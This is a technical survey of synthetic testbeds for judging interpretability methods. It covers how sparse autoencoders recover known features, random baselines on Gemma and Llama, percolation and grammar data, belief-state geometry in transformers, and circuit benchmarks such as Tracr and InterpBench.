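Features can form a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "poodle" has a parent such as "dog". If the parent is inactive, the generator sets the child's strength to zero. Children of the same parent exclude each other, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. These constraints would make children rarer than intended, so the generator draws them more often to compensate. For example, if a child is meant to appear in 2% of inputs and its parent appears in 10%, the child crosses its own threshold 20% of the time, plus a further increase to allow for its siblings.

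**Sum.** The activation is the total of the firing features' directions *uᵢ*, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset:

*h* = *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + … + offset

The standard setting has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Individual features fire on 0.05% to 40% of inputs, and about 34 fire at a time. The hierarchy covers 10,880 of the features, in 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root.

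With 21 features per dimension, the directions have to overlap. The average feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. If that neighbour is active at strength 5 and the feature is inactive, the neighbour contributes 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 to the projection onto the feature's direction, which should be 0. Other active features add or subtract smaller amounts. Activations have an average length of 28, so the projection onto an inactive feature's direction typically differs from zero by about 28/√768, or roughly 1.

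If the errors follow a bell curve, a detector with a threshold of 3 would then misfire on about one input in 740. That hardly matters for a feature present in 5% of inputs, but a feature present in only one input in 2,000 would produce nearly three false alarms for every real occurrence.

### Results in the standard setting

The standard SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave it fewer latents than there are features in the synthetic data, because real models probably contain more features than any SAE has latents. The SAE should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, about 25 of which fire at a time.

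Three scores describe the result. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosines between their directions. F1 treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page gives these averages for SAEs with an L0 of 25:

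| Version | Explained variance | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| JumpReLU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Standard L1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Of these five SAEs, matching pursuit reconstructs best but is the worst at detecting features. Explained variance is one of the few scores available on a real model, and anyone using it to choose among the five would pick matching pursuit and reject Matryoshka.

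Linear probes, trained with the correct labels on the same 4,096 features, reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear method can recover nearly all the information from the activations. The best SAE in the original study scored about 0.09 lower. Part of the difference between versions comes from the sparsity setting. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision, and at an L0 of 20, the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rises from 0.73 to about 0.82.

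*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post from the benchmark's makers, describes leaving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to run experiments in a loop. Overnight, Claude raised F1 to 0.95, above the previous record of 0.88. Within another day, and with some human suggestions, it reached 0.97, matching the probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change, which adds a corrective step after the encoder's initial estimate, came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that Claude found by itself. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 from another method, which drops any latent whose removal would not worsen the reconstruction.

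So the gap between SAEs and probes is not an inherent limit of learning without labels, at least on these activations. But Claude could see the true F1 after every attempt, and nobody can compute that score for a real network. According to the post, some of the gain may come from tuning to this one synthetic model. Early trials on language models gave mixed results, and the corrective step seemed to break at the strength that worked best on the benchmark.

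### Absorption and hedging

Sparsity penalties favor a particular error when features form a hierarchy. Suppose "dog" and "poodle" both fire at strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. Two correct latents incur an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing midway between them incurs a penalty of 1.41 and reconstructs the activation equally well. The SAE therefore tends to learn a "poodle" latent that includes the dog direction and a "dog" latent that fires for every dog except poodles. This error is called feature absorption. A user would see a convincing dog detector that misses some dogs for no apparent reason.

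An SAE that absorbs parent features into their children also needs fewer active latents. According to Decode Research, this is why some versions do better at an L0 of 20 than at the true value of 25. Matryoshka training works against absorption because the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation without a later "poodle" latent, so the "dog" latent has to fire for poodles too.

Hedging is an error in SAEs with too few latents. Suppose feature 2 has no latent of its own and appears only alongside feature 1, in 30% of the inputs that contain it. The reconstruction error is lowest if the latent for feature 1 points along *u*₁ + 0.3*u*₂. If the two features are equally strong and at right angles, the latent's cosine similarity with *u*₁ drops from 1 to 0.96. In SynthSAEBench, 12,288 features have no latent of their own, and many are children of features that have one.

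An experiment described under the Claude post gives an idea of the total effect. Its author trained only the decoder of a 4,096-latent SAE and supplied the true feature strengths in place of the encoder's estimates. MCC reached only about 0.87. An SAE of this width that minimises squared error therefore cannot close most of the remaining gap to a perfect score, however well its encoder works.

### Increasing the overlap

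To vary superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features and an L0 of 25, and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. This raises the closest-neighbour cosine from about 0.11 to about 0.26. They scaled the amount of training data with the size of the SAE, so the most crowded setting received about a third as many activations as the least crowded.

As overlap grew, explained variance fell for most SAEs but rose for matching pursuit, even though matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. In a crowded space, some latent always points close to whatever the latents already chosen leave unexplained. Matching pursuit can use it to reduce the error even if the corresponding feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more expressive encoders can easily overfit, and suggest this is one reason the simple one-step encoder has been so hard to beat.

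A later sweep complicates this conclusion. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, used the same generator with the scaling of children by their parents switched off. These are their MCC scores for SAEs of 4,096 latents, averaged over three runs:

| Version | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 384 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
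| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Standard L1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Matching pursuit declines much less than JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, and at 256 dimensions it has the best score in the table. These scores measure only directions. Matching pursuit's weakest score in the standard setting was F1, which depends on when latents fire, so its latents may have fairly good directions but fire at the wrong times.

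BatchTopK and Matryoshka both did worse at 1,536 dimensions, the least crowded step, than at 768. They had about 200 dead latents or more at 1,536, compared with about 50 at 768. JumpReLU's collapse at 256 dimensions also coincided with more than 1,200 dead latents.

The table also understates the decline, because the score that random directions would get rises along the series. Their MCC would be about 0.15 at 768 dimensions and about 0.26 at 256, since in a crowded space even a random direction lies near some feature. If scores are rescaled so that random directions get 0 and a perfect match gets 1, BatchTopK falls from 0.68 to 0.31 and matching pursuit falls from 0.66 to 0.57.

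Vafaii and colleagues tested their own method, BeFOND, which replaces the encoder with repeated updates in which overlapping latents suppress each other. It is more expressive than a one-step encoder, yet its MCC was 0.80 or 0.81 at every setting from 1,536 dimensions down to 384. They illustrate the reason with a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes likely and the sprinkler much less likely. In their numerical version, the exact probability of the sprinkler falls from 0.29 to 0.03 as the roof goes from ambiguous to wet. BeFOND's estimate falls from 0.23 to 0.02, while the best one-step encoder's falls only from 0.14 to 0.06.

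They also prove that, when the directions overlap, an encoder that reads each latent from one fixed projection cannot compute such probabilities exactly. Removing the suppression at 256 dimensions lowered MCC from 0.69 to 0.28, barely above the score for random directions.

So expressive encoders do not always overfit. The result seems to depend on whether the extra steps compare competing explanations or only reduce the remaining error. Claude's corrective step helped when applied once, but with more than three repetitions, explained variance rose and recovery got worse. BeFOND has an advantage, but it takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

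### Varying correlation and hierarchy

Correlation had a weaker effect than overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation scale, which controls how strongly features depend on the shared random quantities, from 0 to 0.25. Explained variance increased for every version except Matryoshka, apparently because of dead latents. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear pattern. Hedging would produce this combination of better reconstruction and worse detection, because a latent that mixes two features adds less reconstruction error when they usually occur together. Changing the number of shared quantities from 1 to 100 had almost no effect.

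This is only weak evidence that correlation is harmless. The sweep left the hierarchy in place, and a child feature that never fires without its parent is already an extreme case of correlation. To isolate correlation, a series would have to start with the hierarchy switched off.

For hierarchy, the study compares the standard trees with deeper ones that have two children per parent and six levels below the root. Matryoshka again had the best MCC and F1, and matching pursuit the best reconstruction. Matryoshka's lead may come partly from a coincidence of sizes. The upper levels of the standard trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features, and the Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations using only those same numbers of latents. The deeper trees also have levels of those sizes, so the comparison can't rule this out. Two depths are also too few to show at what depth an SAE starts to fail.

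When feature strengths varied more, the recovery score MCC improved, but the other recovery score, F1, fell for every SAE. Occasional very strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a simpler but more crowded testbed, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and no correlation or hierarchy. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the approximate number active at once. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of at least one latent.

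When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200.

In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from 6% of inputs to about 3 in a million, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

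The frequencies explain much of this mismatch. In the second version, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of firings, so an SAE that learned only those would capture around half the variance. Crowding explains the rest. With 32 latents per dimension, a few wrong directions can add up to a good approximation of almost any activation, which must be how three of the SAEs reached 67% in the first version with hardly any correct directions.

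TopK's success is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the hard limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. A related reason may be that whether a TopK latent fires depends on all the others, a case the proof by Vafaii and colleagues doesn't cover. The advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where TopK was as close to its random baselines as the other versions were.

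### Random baselines on real models

Real models have no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether trained SAEs at least beat SAEs that are partly random. They tested SAEs with a frozen decoder, which keeps its random directions throughout training, and SAEs with a frozen encoder, which keeps its random detectors. They also tested a soft-frozen decoder, which can adjust its directions as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The researchers trained these and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, both open language models.

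The results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma are typical. Probing here means classifying texts by a single latent, and editing means changing one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
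| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a fourth test, one language model described what makes a latent fire, and another used the description to predict when it would fire on new text. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90.

The paper's summary, that the baselines match trained SAEs, is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three runs of each.

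Calling the soft-frozen decoder "random" is also an overstatement. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, while random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of at most 0.31, and with that limit editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64.

The results still support the narrower conclusion that a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and they recommend training all three baselines alongside any new version of an SAE.

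Researchers can use synthetic activations to check the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and applied synthetic versions of the tests used on language models. Probing with 16 latents gave an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On harder tasks that combined several features, probing did rank the SAEs in roughly the right order. Another test, spurious correlation removal, did much worse. It ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

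### Why the two testbeds give such different figures

BatchTopK reaches an MCC of 0.76 on SynthSAEBench, while the recovery rate in *Sanity Checks* is below 10%. Some of the difference comes from the activations. The closest-neighbour cosine is about 0.37 in the *Sanity Checks* testbed, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Interference on a silent feature is also stronger in *Sanity Checks*, at about half the strength of a real firing, compared with about a quarter or less in SynthSAEBench.

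Rare features are also much rarer in *Sanity Checks* than in SynthSAEBench. Vafaii and colleagues show that under plain gradient descent, the learned direction of an isolated feature improves at a rate proportional to how often the feature fires. An SAE trained this way would learn the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench 800 times more slowly than the most common one, and the rarest in *Sanity Checks* 20,000 times more slowly. Adam, which is used to train most SAEs, reduces this disparity but does not remove it.

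Differences in scoring widen the gap. MCC is an average, so an SAE whose every latent had a cosine of 0.76 with its feature would score 0.76 on SynthSAEBench and 0% under the 0.8 threshold in *Sanity Checks*. MCC also matches each of the 4,096 latents to only one feature, so the 12,288 features left over don't lower the score. *Sanity Checks* instead counts how many features on the list have a matching latent, so every rare feature that the SAE missed lowers the result.

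Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, so their activations matched those Decode Research used. With *k* set to 20, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Decode Research reports an MCC of 0.75 for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka at the same sparsity, with nearly the same explained variance. The remaining gap must come from the scoring and the training settings.

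The scoring method alone could produce a gap of that size. If an SAE matched 4,096 features with a cosine of 0.75 and the other 12,288 only at the chance level of about 0.14, its average over all 16,384 features would be 0.29. A study can avoid this ambiguity by reporting recovery separately for common and rare features, as Vafaii and colleagues do for the rarest quarter of their features.

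## Networks trained on data with known hidden structure

In tests on artificial activations, the experimenter chooses the directions that the SAE should recover. In a real model, training determines the directions, and they may not correspond to the features anyone expected. In the next design, the experimenter therefore generates data from known hidden variables, trains an ordinary network on it, and checks whether an interpretability method finds those variables in the network's activations.

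Training on data with known hidden structure introduces a new uncertainty, because a network can do its task well without representing the hidden variables as the experimenter does, or at all. Suppose the hidden variable is the season, the inputs include the temperature, and the network has to predict ice-cream sales. The network could predict sales from the temperature alone and never encode the season, in which case an SAE that found no season feature would be correct.

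A linear probe can partly check whether the network represents a variable. But a probe for the season may succeed just because the temperature in the input predicts the season fairly well, so it needs to beat the same probe trained on the raw inputs.

### The percolation model

Percolation theory is the branch of physics that studies clusters of randomly filled sites on a grid. If few sites are filled, the clusters are small. Above a critical density, an infinite cluster appears. Exactly at the critical density, clusters come in all sizes. In a grid with many dimensions, the number of clusters of size *s* then falls as *s*^(−5/2), so clusters of 400 points are 32 times rarer than clusters of 100.

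In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) turn such clusters into a dataset in which each filled site is a data point. They argue that natural data is similar, with concepts that are rare, vary enormously in size and nest inside each other. In high-dimensional space a cluster almost never loops back on itself, so its points and links form a tree.

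Simulating a grid with 100 dimensions is intractable, so Brill and Carlson build the clusters without one. Their algorithm adds points one at a time. Each point starts a new cluster with probability 1/3 and otherwise joins an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to its size. To link the points of a cluster, the algorithm arranges them in a circle in random order, each as its own block. It then repeatedly picks a random point, links it to a random point in the next block, and merges the two blocks. Brill and Carlson prove that this makes every possible tree equally likely, as in a critical cluster. A branching random walk then positions the points in space, placing linked points close together.

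The merges also define the hidden variables. Each point starts with a variable of its own. Every merge creates a new variable that applies to all the points in both blocks and becomes the parent of the two blocks' previous top variables. All the variables get random values with mean 0 and variance 1. The target, which is the number the network has to predict for a point, is the normalised sum of the values on the path from the top of the tree down to that point:

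*y* = (*z*₀ + *z*₁ + … + *z_d*) / √(1 + *d*)

Here *d* is the number of steps in the path. Dividing by the square root keeps the targets on the same scale however long the path is.

For example, take a cluster of four points, A, B, C and D. B and C merge first, which creates a variable *P* for those two. A then joins them, which creates *Q* for A, B and C, and D joins last, which creates *R* for all four. Let *R* = 1.2, *Q* = −0.6 and *P* = 0.9, and let the points' own values be 0.3, 0.5, −1.1 and −0.2.

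| Point | Values on its path | Sum | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, −0.6, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| B | 1.2, −0.6, 0.9, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.2, −0.6, 0.9, −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| D | 1.2, −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

In a cluster of *n* points, the average path has about √(π*n*/2) steps, or about 560 for 200,000 points. Neighbouring points therefore usually share most of their path and have similar targets.

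### What the probes found in the percolation networks

Brill and Carlson generated one dataset with a single cluster of 200,000 points and another with 2 million points in many clusters, from which they dropped clusters with fewer than 500 points. They trained a three-block network on each dataset. The networks explained 94% and 88% of the variation in the targets, respectively, as measured by *R*². Ridge regression, a linear method, explained only 51% and 39%, so the task requires nonlinear computation.

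Copying the target of the nearest other point scored 0.94 and 0.86, which Brill and Carlson use as an estimate of the best achievable result. The networks' accuracy is not evidence that they learned the tree, because this nearest-neighbour lookup matches it without using any hidden variables.

The evidence for hidden variables comes from linear probes, which Brill and Carlson trained to predict the value of the variable at a given depth on each point's path. They grouped the results by statistical weight, which is the number of points a variable covers divided by the square root of its cluster's size. In the example above, *R* has a weight of 2, *Q* of 1.5 and *P* of 1. The weight indicates how much worse a network would perform if it didn't use the variable.

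Probe error fell as weight rose, roughly following a power law, but showed no such pattern with depth in the tree. Some of this fall would occur whatever the probe's input, because a single probe has to predict all the variables at its depth, and a variable that covers most of the points dominates the fit. At the top of a single cluster there is only one variable, and a constant predicts it perfectly.

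The comparison with raw inputs is better evidence. Probes on the activations had consistently lower errors than probes on the inputs, and the advantage was greatest for low-weight variables. Brill and Carlson suggest that the broadest variables are already easy to read from a point's position, so the network does less to make them easier to read.

The probe errors were nearly the same in all three blocks, and probes for partial sums along the path showed no progression either. If the network computed the target by working down the tree, the broad variables might have become readable in earlier layers than the narrow ones.

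All of this evidence is correlational, because Brill and Carlson did not alter the activations to see whether the predictions changed. They also did not test SAEs, though they propose checking whether percolation data makes SAEs split and absorb features as they do on language models.

### Data built from grammars

The percolation tree and the hierarchy in SynthSAEBench's artificial activations are both taxonomic. They sort whole examples into classes and subclasses, as poodles are a subclass of dogs. A subclass never appears without its class, and this pattern underlies feature absorption. A compositional hierarchy instead relates wholes to parts, as a sentence contains a verb phrase, which contains a verb. The same part can belong to many different wholes, so the network has to combine parts to identify the whole.

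The standard compositional testbed is the random hierarchy model, from *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). It is a random grammar with a fixed number of levels, *L*. A symbol at one level can be written as any of *m* different strings of *s* symbols from the level below, and these strings are its synonyms. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) states formally that no two symbols share a string, so every string has exactly one parent.

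In a three-level example, each symbol is replaced by one of four synonymous two-symbol strings, so a class becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. The network receives only the final eight symbols and must predict the class. Seven symbols are replaced, counting the class itself, and each replacement has four options, so each class has 4⁷, or 16,384, possible inputs.

Adding levels to the hidden structure increases the amount of data a network needs. According to *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), a deep network needs roughly *n* × *m*^*L* examples for *n* classes, *m* synonyms and *L* levels, while the number a shallow network needs grows exponentially with the length of the input. With eight classes and four synonyms, a deep network needs about 512 examples at three levels, 2,048 at four and 8,192 at five. If each network in a series were trained on 2,000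 examples, the networks would stop learning the rules at about four levels.

These networks encode higher-level symbols closer to the output, unlike the percolation variables, which showed no order across layers. The tasks may explain the difference, since a network can only identify a high-level symbol after identifying its parts, whereas the broadest percolation variables are the easiest to read from the input. But the networks also have different architectures, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that transformer activations also encode a grammar's hidden symbols, according to *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026).

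*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) varied sparsity, roughly how few of the possible strings a grammar allows, and found that transformers learned dense grammars level by level and sparse ones in a single step. Checkpoints from one training run could therefore serve as a series of networks that have learned progressively more levels, but only if the grammar is dense.

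Fixed tree shapes also make the ground truth unusually clear. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) lets the tree shape vary, so the same stretch of text can come from different hidden variables. The correct answer for a probe is then sometimes a probability for each possible label instead of a single label.

### Sparse autoencoders on formal languages

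*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on three grammars that the authors ranked by complexity. The simplest, Dyck-2, consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions written with the operator first, and English is a small fragment of the language with six parts of speech.

A natural way to generate Expr is to count the expressions still needed. The count starts at 1, an operator with *k* inputs adds *k* − 1, and a digit subtracts 1. In "add 3 negate 5", the count goes from 1 to 2, then 1, 1 and finally 0, when the expression is complete.

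The team trained a small transformer on each language until more than 99% of its output was grammatical, then trained SAEs on the activations after the first of its two blocks. Some latents correlated closely with the expected variables. One Expr latent fired when exactly one more expression was needed, with a correlation of 0.97, and latents for English adjectives and adverbs had correlations of 0.985 and 0.999.

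To test the SAEs as a whole, the team replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the transformer's output was still grammatical. These are averages over several SAE sizes and sparsity settings:

| SAE | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, no normalisation | 49% | 99.9% | 92% |
| TopK, inputs normalised | 50% | 99.8% | 81% |
| TopK, inputs and decoder normalised, with an offset | 3% | 69% | 50% |
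| TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalised | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| L1, no normalisation | 0.01% | 33% | 0.3% |

Dyck-2, supposedly the simplest language, did worst in every row where any language did well. The choice of normalisation could matter more than the language, and changing it took Expr from 99.9% to zero. The three languages do not form a proper series, because they differ in vocabulary (4, 19 and 60 symbols) as well as in the kind of memory they require.

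The most important result comes from a causal test in which Menon and colleagues fixed the Expr counting latent at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum while the transformer completed unfinished sequences. Four of these sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the transformer produced exactly those numbers at every setting. Fixing the adjective latent had essentially no effect either. The Expr transformer must track the count somehow to finish the sequences correctly, but it evidently doesn't rely on this latent. Other latents may carry the same information.

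The team then added a term to the SAE's training loss. It blends the latents of two similar tokens and penalises the SAE if the transformer's output differs from the same blend of the two original outputs. With this term, turning up an adjective latent made nouns more likely, as it should, since only nouns can follow adjectives in this grammar. But the share of grammatical output dropped sharply once the effect became large.

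The method also worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and it failed for everything in Dyck-2 and Expr. The new term rewards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. What can follow an adjective, verb or adverb doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, whereas bracket depth and the expression count depend on everything that came before. So the method finds the causal features that need the least computation.

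*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) later used a formal language to compare SAE designs, and found that each latent in the SpaDE design responded mostly to a single part of speech. The paper varied the sparsity of the SAEs rather than the complexity of the language.

### Hidden Markov processes and belief states

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol that depends on its current state. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state, but can keep a probability for each one. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state, and the rule for updating it is

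new belief in state *j* ∝ (chance of the symbol in state *j*) × Σ (old belief in state *i*) × (chance of moving from *i* to *j*)

In an invented example with three states, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It emits the symbol matching its state with probability 0.8 and each other symbol with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees symbol 1 should hold the belief (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) over the three states. If symbol 2 comes next, the belief becomes (0.375, 0.555, 0.07).

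Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. For some processes, the beliefs after all possible sequences form an intricate fractal, which gives a very specific prediction about a network's activations. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found a linear projection of a transformer's final activations that closely matched the predicted fractal. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that intermediate layers contain related but different fractals, which they explain by the way transformers have to compute the beliefs. A method that reported one of these intermediate fractals would describe the network correctly, even though the result would differ from an optimal observer's beliefs.

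Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained a transformer on symbols that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes running at once. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. Tracking the processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1, or 242, dimensions, while tracking them separately takes two each, or 10 in total. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations, whereas joint tracking would need 135. The result was similar in a wider network with ample room for joint tracking, and the transformer still tracked the processes separately when each depended on the ones before it in a chain.

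They then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, in increasing proportions. Since an observer can't tell which symbols are noise, the correct beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks nevertheless collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. At higher noise levels, they expanded into more dimensions only later. Early in training, a method that reported five separate variables would have described the network correctly, even though the best predictor of the data also needs the correlations between them.

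Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested an SAE-based method on a transformer trained on five processes of the same types. The method groups SAE latents that point into the same small subspace and fits a triangle or similar shape to each group. It recovered all five processes, with an average *R*² of 0.61. Three of the processes differed only in two numerical parameters, but their scores were 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31. These figures come from the best of many SAE and grouping settings, which Levinson chose knowing the correct answer. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, 5 of 13 candidate groups passed the main test: the fitted coordinates had to predict the next word better than any single latent did.

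In the latest follow-up, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model writes documents while the experimenter adds one of eight SAE directions to its activations at each word. The active direction is the hidden state, which stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A second, smaller transformer then trains on about 100 million tokens (words or word pieces) of this text.

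An ideal observer that knows the writer's exact probabilities could identify the current state 76% of the time. A linear probe on the second transformer identified it 58% of the time, and the probe's *R*² against the observer's beliefs was 0.49. On the same documents, the *R*² was 0.41 for a control transformer trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven. So most of the 0.49 comes from recognising the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the second transformer learned how the state moves.

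Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each state, and the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. This ring was misleading because activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring, so each average is pulled towards its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only the words before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A search across all planes still found a circle, which explained 38% of the variance between the averages. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it ranked near the middle in both control transformers.

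### Which settings could form a series

| Testbed | Settings that raise complexity | What researchers have varied |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Cluster size, since four times as many points double the average path | Two datasets, which also differ in number of clusters, network width and training time |
| Random hierarchy model | Levels, synonyms, sparsity of the grammar | All three, but to study how networks learn |
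| Formal languages | Depth of nesting, number of rules | Three languages that differ in several ways at once |
| Hidden Markov processes | Number of processes, states per process, noise | Noise, in steps, to measure the dimensions used |
| Variable planted in text | Number of states, how they are connected | Ring or free jumps, always with eight states |

The noise experiment by Shai and colleagues comes closest to a complete series, and Levinson has already applied an SAE method to a network of nearly the same kind. Combining the two would take little compute because the transformers have only three or four layers. At higher noise levels, however, the network's representation changes from separate to more joint tracking during training. The experimenter would first need to measure the number of dimensions in each network, and then score the method against the structure the network has at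 that point.

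## Small networks trained or built to run an algorithm

A researcher can know which hidden variables a network represents without knowing how it computes with them, so some testbeds make the computation itself the ground truth. One method is to write an algorithm into a network's weights, which guarantees a known answer but may produce an unnatural network. The other is to train a very small network on a simple task and then work out which algorithm it learned.

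### Compiling programs into transformers

Tracr, released in 2023, is a compiler that turns programs written in the language RASP into transformers. RASP's operations match those of a transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and its MLPs, which process each position separately. One standard program reports what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". For the input x a x c, it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP in the first layer marks each symbol as x or not x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. A method for finding circuits should pick out those two components.

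Compiled transformers look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero and that none of the features are in superposition. A method could do well on such a network just by looking for nonzero weights and activations.

### Training a network to use a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs. They first chose which component should do each job in the program. They then trained the network with interchange interventions, in which the network processes one input while one of its components receives the activations it would have had on another input.

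Suppose the first input is x a a a, with a final answer of 1/4, and the second is x x x a, with a final answer of 3/4. If the program runs on the first input but takes its marks from the second, its answer changes to 3/4. The experimenter makes the same swap in the network component chosen for marking and penalises the network if it outputs anything other than 3/4.

This training has a loophole, because it never tests the components outside the chosen circuit. One of them could be doing part of the work. The strict version of the training closes the loophole by swapping activations in those components too, and penalising any change in the output. In the example, swapping an unused head has to leave the answer at 1/4. The full training loss is

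loss = ordinary error + interchange error + *w* × strictness error

with *w* between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of swap on every validation input. When they left out the strictness term, components outside the circuit often still affected the output.

Even so, the ground truth is imperfect. The strictness term stops unused components from changing the answer when the input changes, but they can still contribute a constant amount. Replacing their activations with their averages had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable, but accept that the result may mean the circuits are "not entirely true".

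### How circuit-finding methods scored

The benchmark contains 86 networks, and the first evaluation used the 16 main ones. The evaluation scored each method by how well the method ranked the connections in a network. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, did not show which was better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, did poorly. The performance of a refined version that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

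The poor result for plain gradients may be an artefact of the testbed. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every swap perfectly. A method that depends on gradients could therefore fail on these networks but work on ordinary ones.

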